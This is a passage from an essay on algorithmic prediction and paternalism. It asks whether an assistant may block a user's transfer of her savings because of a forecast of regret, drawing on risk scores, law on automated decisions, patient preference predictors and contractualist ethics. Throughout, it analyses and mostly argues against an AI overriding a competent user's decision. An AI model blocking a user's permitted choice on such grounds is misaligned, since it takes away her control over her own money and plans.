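Even the weaker forecasts more than double the number of people found. With those forecasts, screening more people helps considerably more than a large improvement in prediction would. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that small increases in screening usually help more than small improvements in accuracy, unless the forecasts explain almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. They found much the same in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. An agency's choice should also depend on what each option costs.

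But they assume that a false positive does no harm. That is reasonable if screening means an interview about benefits. If it meant blocking a transfer, doubling the number of people screened would help 51 more people and wrongly stop 149 more. An assistant's makers could follow the advice when deciding whom to offer a conversation about cash flow, but not when deciding whose transfers to block.

Waiting for better forecasts can also mean helping fewer of the people most at risk. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models an agency that learns more about each person every month, while the people most at risk drop out of the population first. Suppose 50 families each have a 50% chance of eviction every month, and another 50 each have a 5% chance. The agency has 20 vouchers that prevent eviction. If it acts now on rough forecasts, perhaps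 14 vouchers reach high-risk families. If it waits three months for perfect forecasts, only about six of the 50 high-risk families are still in their homes.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the agency's ranking of the remaining people can get worse even as its forecast for each person improves, because those who are left are harder to tell apart. The case for acting early is stronger when risks are more unequal and the budget is larger. This argument is a good reason to offer help on the basis of an uncertain forecast, but it assumes, as the work on screening does, that the person wants the help.

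### When the other judge is the user

Meehl himself described when a person should ignore a formula. If it gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, a person should disregard the forecast because the formula doesn't account for broken legs. Meehl thought such cases were rare, and that experts who are allowed to overrule a formula believe they have found one far too often.

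His comparisons and the bail study tested formulas against outsiders, such as psychologists or judges. With an override, the comparison is with the user, who is much more likely to know about the broken leg. The finding that formulas outperform outside experts therefore doesn't carry over to her.

She may still wrongly believe she is an exception, as most people who start businesses presumably hope to be. But the relevant comparison is between the model alone and a user who has seen its forecast, and the studies of experts and judges did not make that comparison.

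### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Few systems of this kind have been tested for long-term effects. Wisconsin launched one in 2012 that uses more than 40 facts about each public-school pupil and her school to score her chances of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 pupils who received scores in eighth grade, at about age 13.

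The scores ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80, but most pupils labelled high risk still graduated on time. The on-time graduation rate was just under 70% for that group, 83% for those labelled moderate risk and nearly 97% for those labelled low risk.

The scores were poor estimates of probability, though. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that a score of 60 means that 60% of similar earlier pupils graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores consistently understated pupils' chances, and by different amounts for different groups. White pupils with scores of around 35 graduated at the same rate, 80%, as non-White pupils with scores of around 60. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils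 who were equally at risk.

To test whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and below the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These pupils were nearly identical, but schools were supposed to attend to the high-risk ones first. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12. The label may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

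Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data, including data on individual pupils, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. They then looked at the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk. The on-time graduation rate was 61% for the pupils picked with individual data and 68% for those picked with school and district data alone. If help raises each such pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, it produces 50 extra graduates per 1,000 pupils in either group, so the individual scores add nothing.

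That conclusion depends on help working equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. The individual model finds 390 future non-graduates per 1,000 pupils and the school-level model finds 320. If help instead enabled one in eight of those pupils to graduate on time, the individual model would lead to 49 extra graduates and the school-level model to 40. School-level targeting also misses struggling pupils in good schools. But it needs no file on each child and allows remedies such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it would also be easier to act on. Much of the result comes from segregation, since five of the state's more than 500 schools produce 10% of its dropouts. The researchers caution against applying the result to very different places.

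The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023, saying it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs. In August 2026 its website still listed them as unavailable.

### How the law has responded

Wisconsin also produced the leading American judgment on risk scores in sentencing, *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using a score built on data about other people violated his right to an individualized sentence. He also objected that he couldn't check how COMPAS worked, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret.

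The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had other reasons for it, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. But the Wisconsin court ruled that judges may not use risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings with every score, including one that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual. That warning is correct, but it gives judges no guidance on how much weight to give a group's reoffending rate when sentencing one of its members.

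European law focuses on who makes the decision. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

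In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on that score. By the same reasoning, a company that sold regret scores could fall under Article 22 even if another company's assistant did the blocking. In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract. It added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

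Since then, lawmakers have moved towards allowing more automated decisions. A 2025 British law permits most of them if people can object and get human review, with tighter limits for sensitive data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision.

Blocking a transfer of someone's life savings would probably count as a significant effect. The assistant's makers would most likely rely on consent or on the contract. The user could then insist that a person review the block and hear her reasons, but Article 22 wouldn't require the reviewer to release the money.

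## Whether statistics about other people can justify acting on this one

Wisconsin judges must receive a warning that a risk score identifies a group of offenders and not a particular one. The warning reflects an old worry in the law about naked statistical evidence, which consists only of rates in a group to which a person belongs. Courts are reluctant to decide a case on such evidence alone, even when the rate is very high. The 80% score is evidence of this kind, because it is the rate of regret among earlier users who matched her on the recorded facts. If this reluctance is justified, an accurate score may still be the wrong kind of reason for stopping her.

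### The crowd and the bus

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo whose organizers know how many people attended and how many paid, but not who paid. Suppose there are 1,000 spectators and only 100 paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and they sue one spectator for the price of admission. In a civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The probability that this spectator didn't pay is 90%, yet most people think the organizers should lose.

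The risk of error doesn't explain why. Suppose half the crowd at another rodeo paid, and a guard at the gate is right about who paid nine times in ten. When he testifies that a spectator didn't pay, there is also a 90% chance that she didn't. Courts accept testimony like his, though one in ten verdicts based on it would be wrong.

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, discusses a similar puzzle, adapted from a Massachusetts judgment of 1945. A blue bus hits Jane's car. One company runs 99% of the city's blue buses and another runs the rest, and a somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the smaller company. If the witness is right 80% of the time, his testimony divides the odds of 99 to 1 by four, which still leaves a probability of about 96% that the larger company's bus hit Jane. Most American courts would nevertheless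 not hold the larger company liable, and the consensus among legal scholars is that even a share of 999 buses in 1,000 wouldn't be enough without some evidence about the particular bus.

### A causal link to the person

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence against someone needs an appropriate causal connection to what she did. The guard's report that the spectator didn't pay has this connection, because he made it after seeing her climb the fence. The fact that 899 other people didn't pay lacks it, because that fact neither caused her to climb the fence nor resulted from her doing so.

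The connection can also run forwards, as when a motive helps to cause a crime. A forecast has to rely on connections of this sort, because the user's regret hasn't happened yet and can't have caused anything. One fact behind her score might be that she has never run a business, and her inexperience could help to cause a failure that she would regret. But a model trained only for accuracy would also use her postcode if several people who lived there had regretted their transfers, even though the postcode may have no causal connection to her prospects.

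Thomson's requirement would therefore exclude some facts from the score without ruling out scores altogether. It also gives the user rather little protection, because inexperience may cause failure in general without causing hers.

### Evidence that would be the same if she had paid

In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different explanation based on sensitivity. Evidence for a claim is sensitive if it would have been different had the claim been false. If the spectator had paid, the guard would probably have said so, but the organizers' figures would have been almost identical.

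Enoch, Spectre and Fisher argue for sensitivity mainly because of incentives, and don't think courts should value it for its own sake. Someone at the gate who knows the guard is watching can reduce her chance of losing a lawsuit from 90% to 10% by paying. If the court relies on the share of the crowd that didn't pay, she will lose whether she pays or not, so the threat of a lawsuit gives her no reason to pay.

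The user's score looks insensitive too, since it would be 80% whether or not she was going to regret the transfer. But sensitivity is a strict test for a forecast. Some outcomes depend on events that haven't happened when the forecast is made, such as the death of Bella's father in the Fragile Families study. No evidence available at that point can vary with such an outcome, so even a careful forecast of it would fail the test.

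The point about incentives applies better to the assistant. If it blocks her because of her age and inexperience, she can't get the money released by writing a budget or finding customers in advance, but if a signed order would lower her score, she has a reason to get one. Still, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher were explaining how courts should deter people from breaking the law, and a user who invests her own savings isn't doing anything that needs to be deterred.

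### The right to be treated as an individual

The spectator might also object that the court is judging her by what other people did, and that she has a right to be treated as an individual. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Benjamin Eidelson disagree about what this right would require.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2011) holds that we treat someone as an individual if we use all the relevant information about her that is reasonably available, statistical or not. If the rodeo's organizers can't find out anything else, a verdict based on the 90% meets this standard, so the right to be treated as an individual doesn't explain why the verdict seems wrong. The standard is harder for an assistant to meet, because it is already talking with the user and can ask whether she has customers, how long she has planned the business and what she would live on if it failed. If it blocked her on the score without asking,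 it would ignore information it could easily get. But if it asks, takes her answers into account and still arrives at 80%, she has no further complaint under Lippert-Rasmussen's standard.

Eidelson's 2013 account requires us to give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has used her autonomy to shape her life, and not to judge her future choices in a way that disparages her ability to make them. An assistant could consider hundreds of facts about a user's age, income and neighbourhood and still fail the first requirement if it ignored the ten years she spent learning a trade and saving for her own workshop. It would fail the second if it assumed that she would give up after the first bad month because people like her usually do. A forecast that interest rates will ruin her business wouldn't violate the second requirement, because it assumes nothing about her choices.

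Eidelson comes closer to what people resent about such scores, but on his account, an assistant could need a good deal of surveillance to respect someone as an individual, because the evidence of how she has shaped her life is mostly in her messages, diaries and spending. She may prefer that the assistant know less about her and leave the decision to her.

### Is all evidence statistical?

Lippert-Rasmussen and the legal scholar Frederick Schauer both doubt that individualized evidence is different in kind from statistical evidence. We believe the guard because people who stand at a gate and watch are usually right about what they saw, which is a statistic about other witnesses. A DNA match convinces a jury because very few people share the profile. If courts refused all evidence that relies on how things usually go, they would have no evidence left.

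This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that testimony is free of statistics, but it doesn't show that the guard's answers are equivalent to the crowd's rate. The guard's answers have an error rate, but they depend on whether this spectator paid, which hardly affects the crowd's rate. The user's score and her answer differ in the same way when the assistant asks what she would do if the business failed. The assistant may need to know how other people who gave the same answer fared in order to interpret hers. But her answer can differ from that of someone with an identical score, and can reflect plans that nobody else has.

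### Predicting what a patient would want

Philosophers and doctors have argued for almost twenty years about a real proposal to act on such statistics. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) estimates that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when a key decision about their treatment is due. Few have left an advance directive, a document that sets out what treatment they want. A surrogate, usually a close relative, then has to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment.

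Surrogates often mispredict which treatments a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients read hypothetical scenarios, such as a stroke that left them in a coma, and said whether they would want a given treatment. Their surrogates predicted the answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those assigned by law.

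Shalowitz and colleagues also found that talking about treatment beforehand didn't make surrogates more accurate, but the evidence is mixed. Among the studies of cognitive impairment in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, one with 50 pairs linked earlier conversations to a 29% increase in accuracy.

Shalowitz and colleagues then compared surrogates with a single rule for everybody, based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she would have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise that she doesn't. Although it used no information about the patient as a person, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4% in the scenarios where the researchers could compare them. These scenarios were probably easier than average, and some were so vague that the researchers had to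 decide what the rule would predict.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into the patient preference predictor. They proposed a large survey asking people about their background, values and experiences, and which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would find patterns in the answers, and doctors would enter an unconscious patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that she would want, say, a ventilator. Rid and Wendler described three ways to use the result. It could inform the conversation between doctors and relatives, settle the decision unless a surrogate objected, or settle it unless there was a compelling reason to think the patient's values were different.

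*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first machine-learning model for predicting patients' preferences. It uses survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, and its average accuracy was up to 70.6%.

| Who or what makes the prediction | Cases | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | All 16 studies | 68% |
| Surrogates | Scenarios suitable for the comparison | 78.4% |
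| One rule for everybody | The same scenarios | 78.5% |
| Machine-learning model | Swiss survey data | Up to 70.6% |

Only the second and third rows can be compared directly, because the Swiss model was tested on different questions and different people. Accuracy also depends heavily on how much people agree, because a predictor can do well just by giving every patient the majority's answer.

### The charge of naked statistical evidence

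Sharadin tests the predictor with a hypothetical case, stressing that no one advocates treating patients this way. You wrote an advance directive refusing palliative care in exactly your current situation, but the doctors give you the care anyway because 99.94% of people with your demographic characteristics want it. You seem to have a serious complaint, but people can be mistaken about their own preferences, so following the statistic may be more likely to give you what you want than following your directive.

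The result in this example depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose directives misstate people's wishes one time in 100, equally often in each direction. Your directive refusing the care then divides the odds that you want it, 1,666 to 1, by 99, which still leaves a probability of about 94%. But if the group's rate were 70%, close to the accuracy of actual predictors, a directive that was right only 80% of the time would bring the probability down to 37%. So with any realistic predictor, the evidence favours following the directive, and the philosophical puzzle arises only for predictors far better than any that exist.

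Sharadin considers two explanations of what seems wrong. The first is that using the rate treats your preferences as if your age, sex and education determined them, which insults your capacity to form them for reasons. The second, which he finds more tempting, is that nothing is wrong and the insult is only apparent. Suppose a guest brings his host wine because he knows that listeners to a certain radio station tend to prefer it to ale. She may feel reduced to a type if he explains, "I know you listen to that station," but she has no reason to take offence if he adds that he only wanted to bring something she would like. Sharadin concludes only that anyone troubled by naked statistics in court should also be troubled by them in hospital, and that others need not worry about either use.

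The philosopher Stephen John agreed in a commentary that a prediction needn't claim to know what caused a preference, but he objected to some of the facts a predictor might use. A hypothetical patient, Jane, grew up in a religious family and later decided for herself that its beliefs were true. A predictor that uses her religion relies on something she would rely on herself. If it instead uses her age, which plays no part in how she thinks of herself, it may be equally accurate but respects her less. John thinks this explains why we might prefer a husband or sister to decide even if the predictor is right more often, since relatives at least try to think as the patient would. He doesn't consider the objection decisive, because giving patients what they want also respects them.

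E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler defended the predictor in 2021. They pointed out that a predictor uses a fact such as being born in the Midwest as evidence of what a patient wants, not as a reason for treating her a certain way. In their example, a surrogate named Suarez decides for Tilquin, who is unconscious and never wanted anyone to consider her place of birth. The predictor has a 75% chance of matching her treatment wishes if it uses her place of birth, and a 55% chance if it doesn't. They think using it better serves her autonomy, because the treatment becomes part of her life and her surrogate's reasoning doesn't. They accept that her wish about the method also matters, but as a separate consideration.

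Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, replied that the objection to overriding such a wish is also based on autonomy, and is at least as strong as the autonomy objections they had considered. The disagreement is mostly about what to call the wish, since both sides would give it some weight. Hospitals could ask people in advance whether they want a predictor used. When Wendler and colleagues asked patients in 2016, nearly 80% wanted a predictor to play some part if it made surrogates more accurate, and 15% didn't want it used. Only 7% wanted its prediction followed even if their family objected.

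Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler also answered the objection about naked statistics. A good predictor would use all the available evidence, and in most versions of the proposal, relatives who know that the patient is unusual can say so. They also argued that statistics seem objectionable in court largely because they are used to overturn the default presumption that the defendant isn't liable. When a patient left no instructions and neither option is medically better, there is often no default to overturn. Doctors have to do something, and a weak guess is better than none. This is their strongest argument, but it depends on the patient having left no instructions.

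It also matters who builds the predictor. *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (Sharadin, 2019) comments on the case of Mr T, an 88-year-old Black man who is dying of throat cancer, can't speak, and has no family or friends. One of his doctors has read that Black patients tend to want more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether to conclude that Mr T would want a feeding tube and a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the windpipe).

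Sharadin thinks reasonable people will disagree about which facts a model should include and how much weight each should get. Religion seems acceptable to most people, but a preference for basketball over football doesn't, even if it predicts equally well. Victims of long-term abuse might refuse pain relief because they wrongly believe that they deserve to suffer, and a model shouldn't treat that refusal as their considered wish. If accuracy is the only aim, the data can settle the weights, but the choice of facts would still lead to several defensible models and conflicting answers about Mr T. Sharadin suggests giving the competing models equal weight. That is fairer than picking one arbitrarily, but it only averages several predictions about groups to which Mr T belongs.

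### A predictor built on the patient's own words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed getting around the objection by further training a large language model on text by or about the patient, such as her emails, blog posts and medical records. She could also answer questionnaires or play games involving difficult choices while she was well. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how sure she would be.

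Earp and colleagues give the example of S, a married woman of 26 with a severe brain injury, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to continue being tube-fed. A standard predictor might indicate that most young women with her background would refuse, while a personalized one, drawing on what she had written, might indicate that she would want to continue. They argue that the personalized predictor would be more accurate and would answer critics who object to judging patients by their demographic group.

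Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, grants for the sake of argument that personal data solves the problem of naked statistics. He doubts that the system would work, because a language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. Weather models also make predictions, but nobody expects them to predict medical preferences. He also warns that a system rewarded for accuracy can succeed by making people's preferences easier to predict. An unconscious patient is fairly safe from this, but an assistant that talks to its user every day might produce some of the regret it had forecast if it kept asking whether she was sorry about her business.

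*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) presents a dilemma about the evidence a personalized predictor (a "P4") would use. If the patient's texts contain evidence about the decision, doctors and relatives should read it directly, because training a model on it removes context such as whether she was joking, whom she was talking to and how long ago she wrote it. If the texts contain no such evidence, the model relies on patterns from its original training data. It might have picked up a link between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. Its answer would then be a guess based on other people but written in the patient's style, and her family could easily mistake it for her view.

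Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find relevant passages in the patient's texts, quote them word for word with their date and source, and sort them into those for and against a treatment. Her relatives and doctors would then weigh the passages.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply to many earlier critics. They stress that surrogates also have patchy memories and make confident mistakes, and that some patients have no surrogate. Requiring a predictor to be certain would hold it to a standard that no relative could meet. They regard a model's over-reliance on its original training as a technical problem that developers can reduce by adjusting how they train it on the patient's texts.

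Earp and colleagues also admit that nobody can fully check such predictions, because an incapacitated patient can't confirm them and one who recovers may have changed her mind. The best available tests would be to ask people about hypothetical cases while they are well, or to record the wishes of people who are about to lose capacity and compare those wishes with predictions from earlier data.

They had not finished testing their own prototype when they wrote. They cite the Swiss model as a preliminary success, but it was trained on survey answers, not anyone's private writing, so its 70.6% accuracy is little evidence of how well a predictor trained on emails would do. Both they and Marchegiani also treat the figure of about 85% for Park and colleagues' digital twins as ordinary accuracy, though it was measured relative to how consistent people's own answers were.

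### Does personal data remove the objection?

A prediction rests on more than naked statistical evidence when the data include something the patient said about the decision. Suppose S wrote to a friend, after visiting a relative in a coma, that she would never want to live like that. Her attitude caused her to write the message, so it has the connection Thomson asks for. If she had felt differently, she would probably have written something different. The message also shows how she thought about her own life, which Eidelson wants us to take into account. It could still mislead, because she might have written it in a moment of shock.

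Most of what people write does not bear on the question in this way. Suppose a model uses S's short sentences and late-night online shopping to predict that she would refuse the feeding tube. These facts are about her, but they matter only because they correlate with other people's choices. The prediction is still based on a group, although people with her habits are a smaller group than young women with her background.

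Marchegiani's dilemma does not quite fit the cases in between. S might never have mentioned feeding tubes but have written for years about both her fear of depending on others and her belief that every life is worth living. A search could turn up 200 such passages, and her husband and parents might read them in opposite ways. A model could help by showing how the passages fit together, as long as it cited them. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that refers to a particular email from 1990 and leaves people to judge how much it matters. That is close to Marchegiani's search tool, except that someone would have to check that the email existed.

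The same distinction applies when an assistant has access to a user's messages. If she once wrote that she would rather lose everything than never try, that is evidence about her own attitude to the risk, while a pattern in when she pays her bills is evidence about people who pay at those times. If a single score combines the two, she can't see how much of it rests on other people's behavior, so she can't contest that part.

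### The patient is silent and the user is not

Everyone in this debate uses a predictor when the patient hasn't said what she wanted. Funer and Hempeler set out the usual order of priority for patients who can't decide for themselves. What the patient said she wanted comes first, then what she would probably have wanted, then what would be best for her. Predictors belong on the second level, and their supporters agree that an explicit statement outranks them.

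Part of the reason is that a statement is usually better evidence. Funer and Hempeler also cite Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that writing an advance directive is itself a choice, as well as evidence of what someone would choose. This answers Sharadin's puzzle about the 99.94%. He thought it would be odd for a patient to care whether doctors followed her directive as long as she got what she wanted. But if writing the directive was a decision, doctors who don't follow it overrule her, even if their estimate of her preferences is more accurate.

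The user in the savings case gave her instruction only a minute ago. That instruction sets a default, which is missing in the unconscious patient's case, so the best argument for preference predictors counts against blocking her. The assistant is using a group's rate to overturn her decision, much as the rodeo's organizers want to use one to overturn the presumption that a spectator owes them nothing.

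The two predictors also forecast different things. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a claim that others should act on the answer. The assistant already knows what this user would decide, which is to transfer the money. Its score forecasts how she will feel about that decision in five years. Overriding her on that basis requires an argument that her expected feelings matter more than her choice, and the literature on incapacitated patients doesn't supply one.

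The comparison does help with users who can't be reached. Suppose a user is unconscious after an accident, and her assistant has to either renew the lease on her shop that afternoon or let it lapse, with no instructions from her. The assistant would be right to look for anything she had written about the shop and, if it found nothing, to rely on what similar owners usually want. If she had told it the day before to let the lease lapse, it should do that, even if 90% of owners like her would have renewed.

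## Whether better prediction justifies overriding a competent choice

Anyone who wants to override what a user has said she wants has to answer an objection from chapter IV of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that in matters that concern only one person, outsiders have only general presumptions to go on, and that even when these presumptions are true, outsiders are as likely as not to misapply them to that person.

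Mill objects that outsiders are "as likely as not" to misapply general presumptions to individual cases, which, taken literally, means they get about half of cases wrong. A calibrated score of 80% is wrong for only about 20 in 100 users given that score, and an assistant that has read years of a user's messages doesn't see her life entirely from the outside. Personalized prediction therefore weakens Mill's objection a good deal, but doesn't remove it, because the score is still a presumption drawn from other people's lives.

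Mill also has an argument that doesn't depend on how often outsiders are wrong. He holds that the errors a person makes after ignoring advice and warnings are far less bad than letting others force him towards what they consider his good. Others may advise him, even when he doesn't want to hear it, but he is the final judge. In this passage Mill mostly asserts that coercion is worse than error, and his critics reject that claim.

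### The welfarist case

In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly defends laws that force people to do what is good for them. She would ban cigarettes and limit how much debt people can run up, because psychologists have shown that people reason badly and that education often doesn't help. Cass Sunstein is sympathetic to that research. In his review of her book in The New York Review of Books, he says that whether Mill was right is largely an empirical question.

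Conly imagines sitting next to a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If she told him and he didn't believe her, she would grab his arm, and she thinks leaving him alone out of respect would be cruel. She argues that there is no sharp line between this case and less obvious ones. People can be more or less informed, and pricing cigarettes out of someone's reach has much the same effect as banning them. She judges interference only by whether it gives people more than it takes from them, including the psychological burden it imposes.

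A welfarist can apply this test to the savings case. No one, including the user herself, has more than probabilities to go on about her future. In the imagined trial, blocking raised the share of users who did well from 20% to 50%, so on the evidence anyone has, the block more than doubles her chance of doing well. If she would have succeeded without it, the welfarist can say that she was unlucky and that blocking her was still right, just as a doctor who chooses the treatment with the best chance hasn't acted wrongly if it fails.

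But the evidence has to include her refusal, and in that example the block made things worse for users who would refuse it. The welfarist argument therefore applies only where the block improves prospects even for people who refuse it. From here on, we assume that it does.

### Prospects or results

Philosophers disagree about whether good prospects justify a policy to someone who ends up losing by it. Most of this debate is within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is right if one can justify it to each person. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The safe one saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The risky one gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death.

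Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Each child's expected value is then 8 with the safe vaccine and 9.99 with the risky one. Frick chooses the risky vaccine, although about 1,000 children will die, because it was the best choice for each child. Scanlon's original approach, which compares results, favours the safe vaccine because some child will almost certainly die from the virus if everyone gets the risky one, and death is worse than a paralysed leg. Scanlon has since changed his mind, partly because of Frick.

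Rüger objects to Frick's view with a case about 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must choose whether a villain kills the hostage in the last box or injures the other 25, reducing the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, contractualists agree that you should save her, since no one else stands to lose nearly as much. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain kills whoever is in the last box and 9.52 if he doesn't. On Frick's view, you should then let that person die. Rüger can't see why hiding the hostages' faces should make this difference.

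In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) distinguishes ignorance from real chance. He imagines a dust cloud that will kill the one Californian who has a certain gene. Nobody knows who that is, but this person can object as someone facing certain death. If a truly random roulette wheel will instead pick the victim later, each Californian can object only to a tiny risk.

By Steuwer's standard, a 20% chance of doing well may be the wrong figure for some users. One may already have a buyer for her first year's stock, which the assistant hasn't recorded. She can object to the block because her prospects were always better than 20%. Another user would have succeeded only through luck that hadn't happened yet, so 20% was accurate for her.

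Judging override policies by results alone leads to odd conclusions. Among thousands of users, blocking transfers will almost certainly stop someone who would have been glad of hers, and never blocking will almost certainly let someone make a transfer she regrets. If we compare only the largest individual loss under each policy, the probability of regret makes no difference. The assistant must not block anyone, even at a 99% chance of regret, if a mistaken block is twice as bad as a regretted transfer, but it must block people with a 1% chance of regret if the regretted transfer is worse. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms that actually happen and the risks people face.

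*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging by prospects alone can't explain why people who lose from a risky but beneficial practice should receive compensation. A company that judged this way could stop a user from starting a business that would have succeeded, then tell her that it had done what was best for her at the time and owed her nothing.

Frick's argument about the vaccine is persuasive partly because the patients are children, so someone else has to decide for them. The user is an adult who has already decided. A surgeon can justify a failed operation to a patient by saying that it gave her the best chance, but not if she had refused it. Good prospects can make blocking the transfer a reasonable bet on the user's welfare, but they don't entitle the assistant to make that bet with her money.

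### What outsiders do not know

Economists have developed Mill's point about ignorance. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman (2009) borrow from Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners could never collect the scattered facts that buyers and sellers use. Rizzo and Whitman argue that someone who wants to correct another person's choices needs to know what that person really wants, how strong her biases are, how those biases interact and what she already does to control them.

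Interactions between biases are especially easy to miss. Suppose a user is overconfident about her business but also impatient, so she dislikes working now for later rewards. Her overconfidence makes her work harder, which may offset her impatience and leave her working about the right amount. An assistant that noticed and corrected only the overconfidence would make her work too little.

Rizzo and Whitman also cite a 2005 study of gifts by Joel Waldfogel. People got 10% to 18% more value per dollar from things they bought themselves than from gifts, even though the givers were friends and relatives. Only partners, and possibly grandparents, chose about as well as the recipients. Rizzo and Whitman infer that officials would choose even worse than friends and relatives. But the study was about goods like sweaters and CDs. Also, an assistant with years of a user's data may be closer to a partner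 than to an official in how well it knows her tastes.

Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, concede that policymakers who knew all the relevant facts could make people better off by those people's own standards. They add that such policymakers would design a separate policy for every person. They accuse Sunstein of assuming away the knowledge problem by asking what we should do if policymakers had such knowledge. In one study they cite, 29% of participants gave too much weight to the present when making choices about money and 37% gave too much to the future, so any uniform correction would push many of them the wrong way.

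This is a serious objection to existing predictors, which capture only a small part of what is particular to each person. But the objection is to what they miss, and better data and models could in principle resolve most of it.

### Whose measure of welfare?

A model could perfectly predict two conflicting choices without showing which of them should count. Suppose a woman prefers $100 in two years to $85 in one year, but a year later takes the $85 at once rather than wait for the $100. Her first choice makes sense if a year's wait makes the $100 worth $90 to her, and her second makes sense if it makes the $100 worth only $80. Economists who favour paternalism usually treat the patient choice as her true preference. Rizzo and Whitman ask what justifies this, since she would be equally consistent if she were always impatient. More data would not obviously answer their question.

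If a user wants to start a business at 35 and will regret it at 40, an accurate forecast of that regret shows that her present and future selves disagree, but not that the older one is right.

Measuring satisfaction instead of regret doesn't avoid the problem, because people adapt. If the assistant blocks a user, she may stay in a job she wanted to leave and gradually become content with it, and the company would count her as a success. But she might have preferred a harder life running her own workshop, and might have known when she asked for the transfer that it would probably make her less happy.

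Conly says she wants to help people reach their own goals, so she would have to let the user go ahead if the workshop is really what the user wants. But she also points out that people often only "sort of know" the dangers they face, like motorcyclists who know the statistics but don't vividly imagine a head injury. Still, if the assistant treated every refusal to follow its forecast as a failure to understand it, nobody could ever count as knowingly choosing a risk.

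*Positive Alignment* asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination of them should choose the measure. If nobody decides this deliberately, the company training the model will choose the measure when it decides which outcome to train on.

### Respect

Kantian philosophers would object to an override even if it made the user better off by a measure she accepted. On their view, a competent adult has the authority to set her own goals and decide how to pursue them. Someone who substitutes his judgment for hers denies her that authority, even if his judgment is better. *Against Paternalism*, a reply to Conly, similarly says that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously, not just their welfare.

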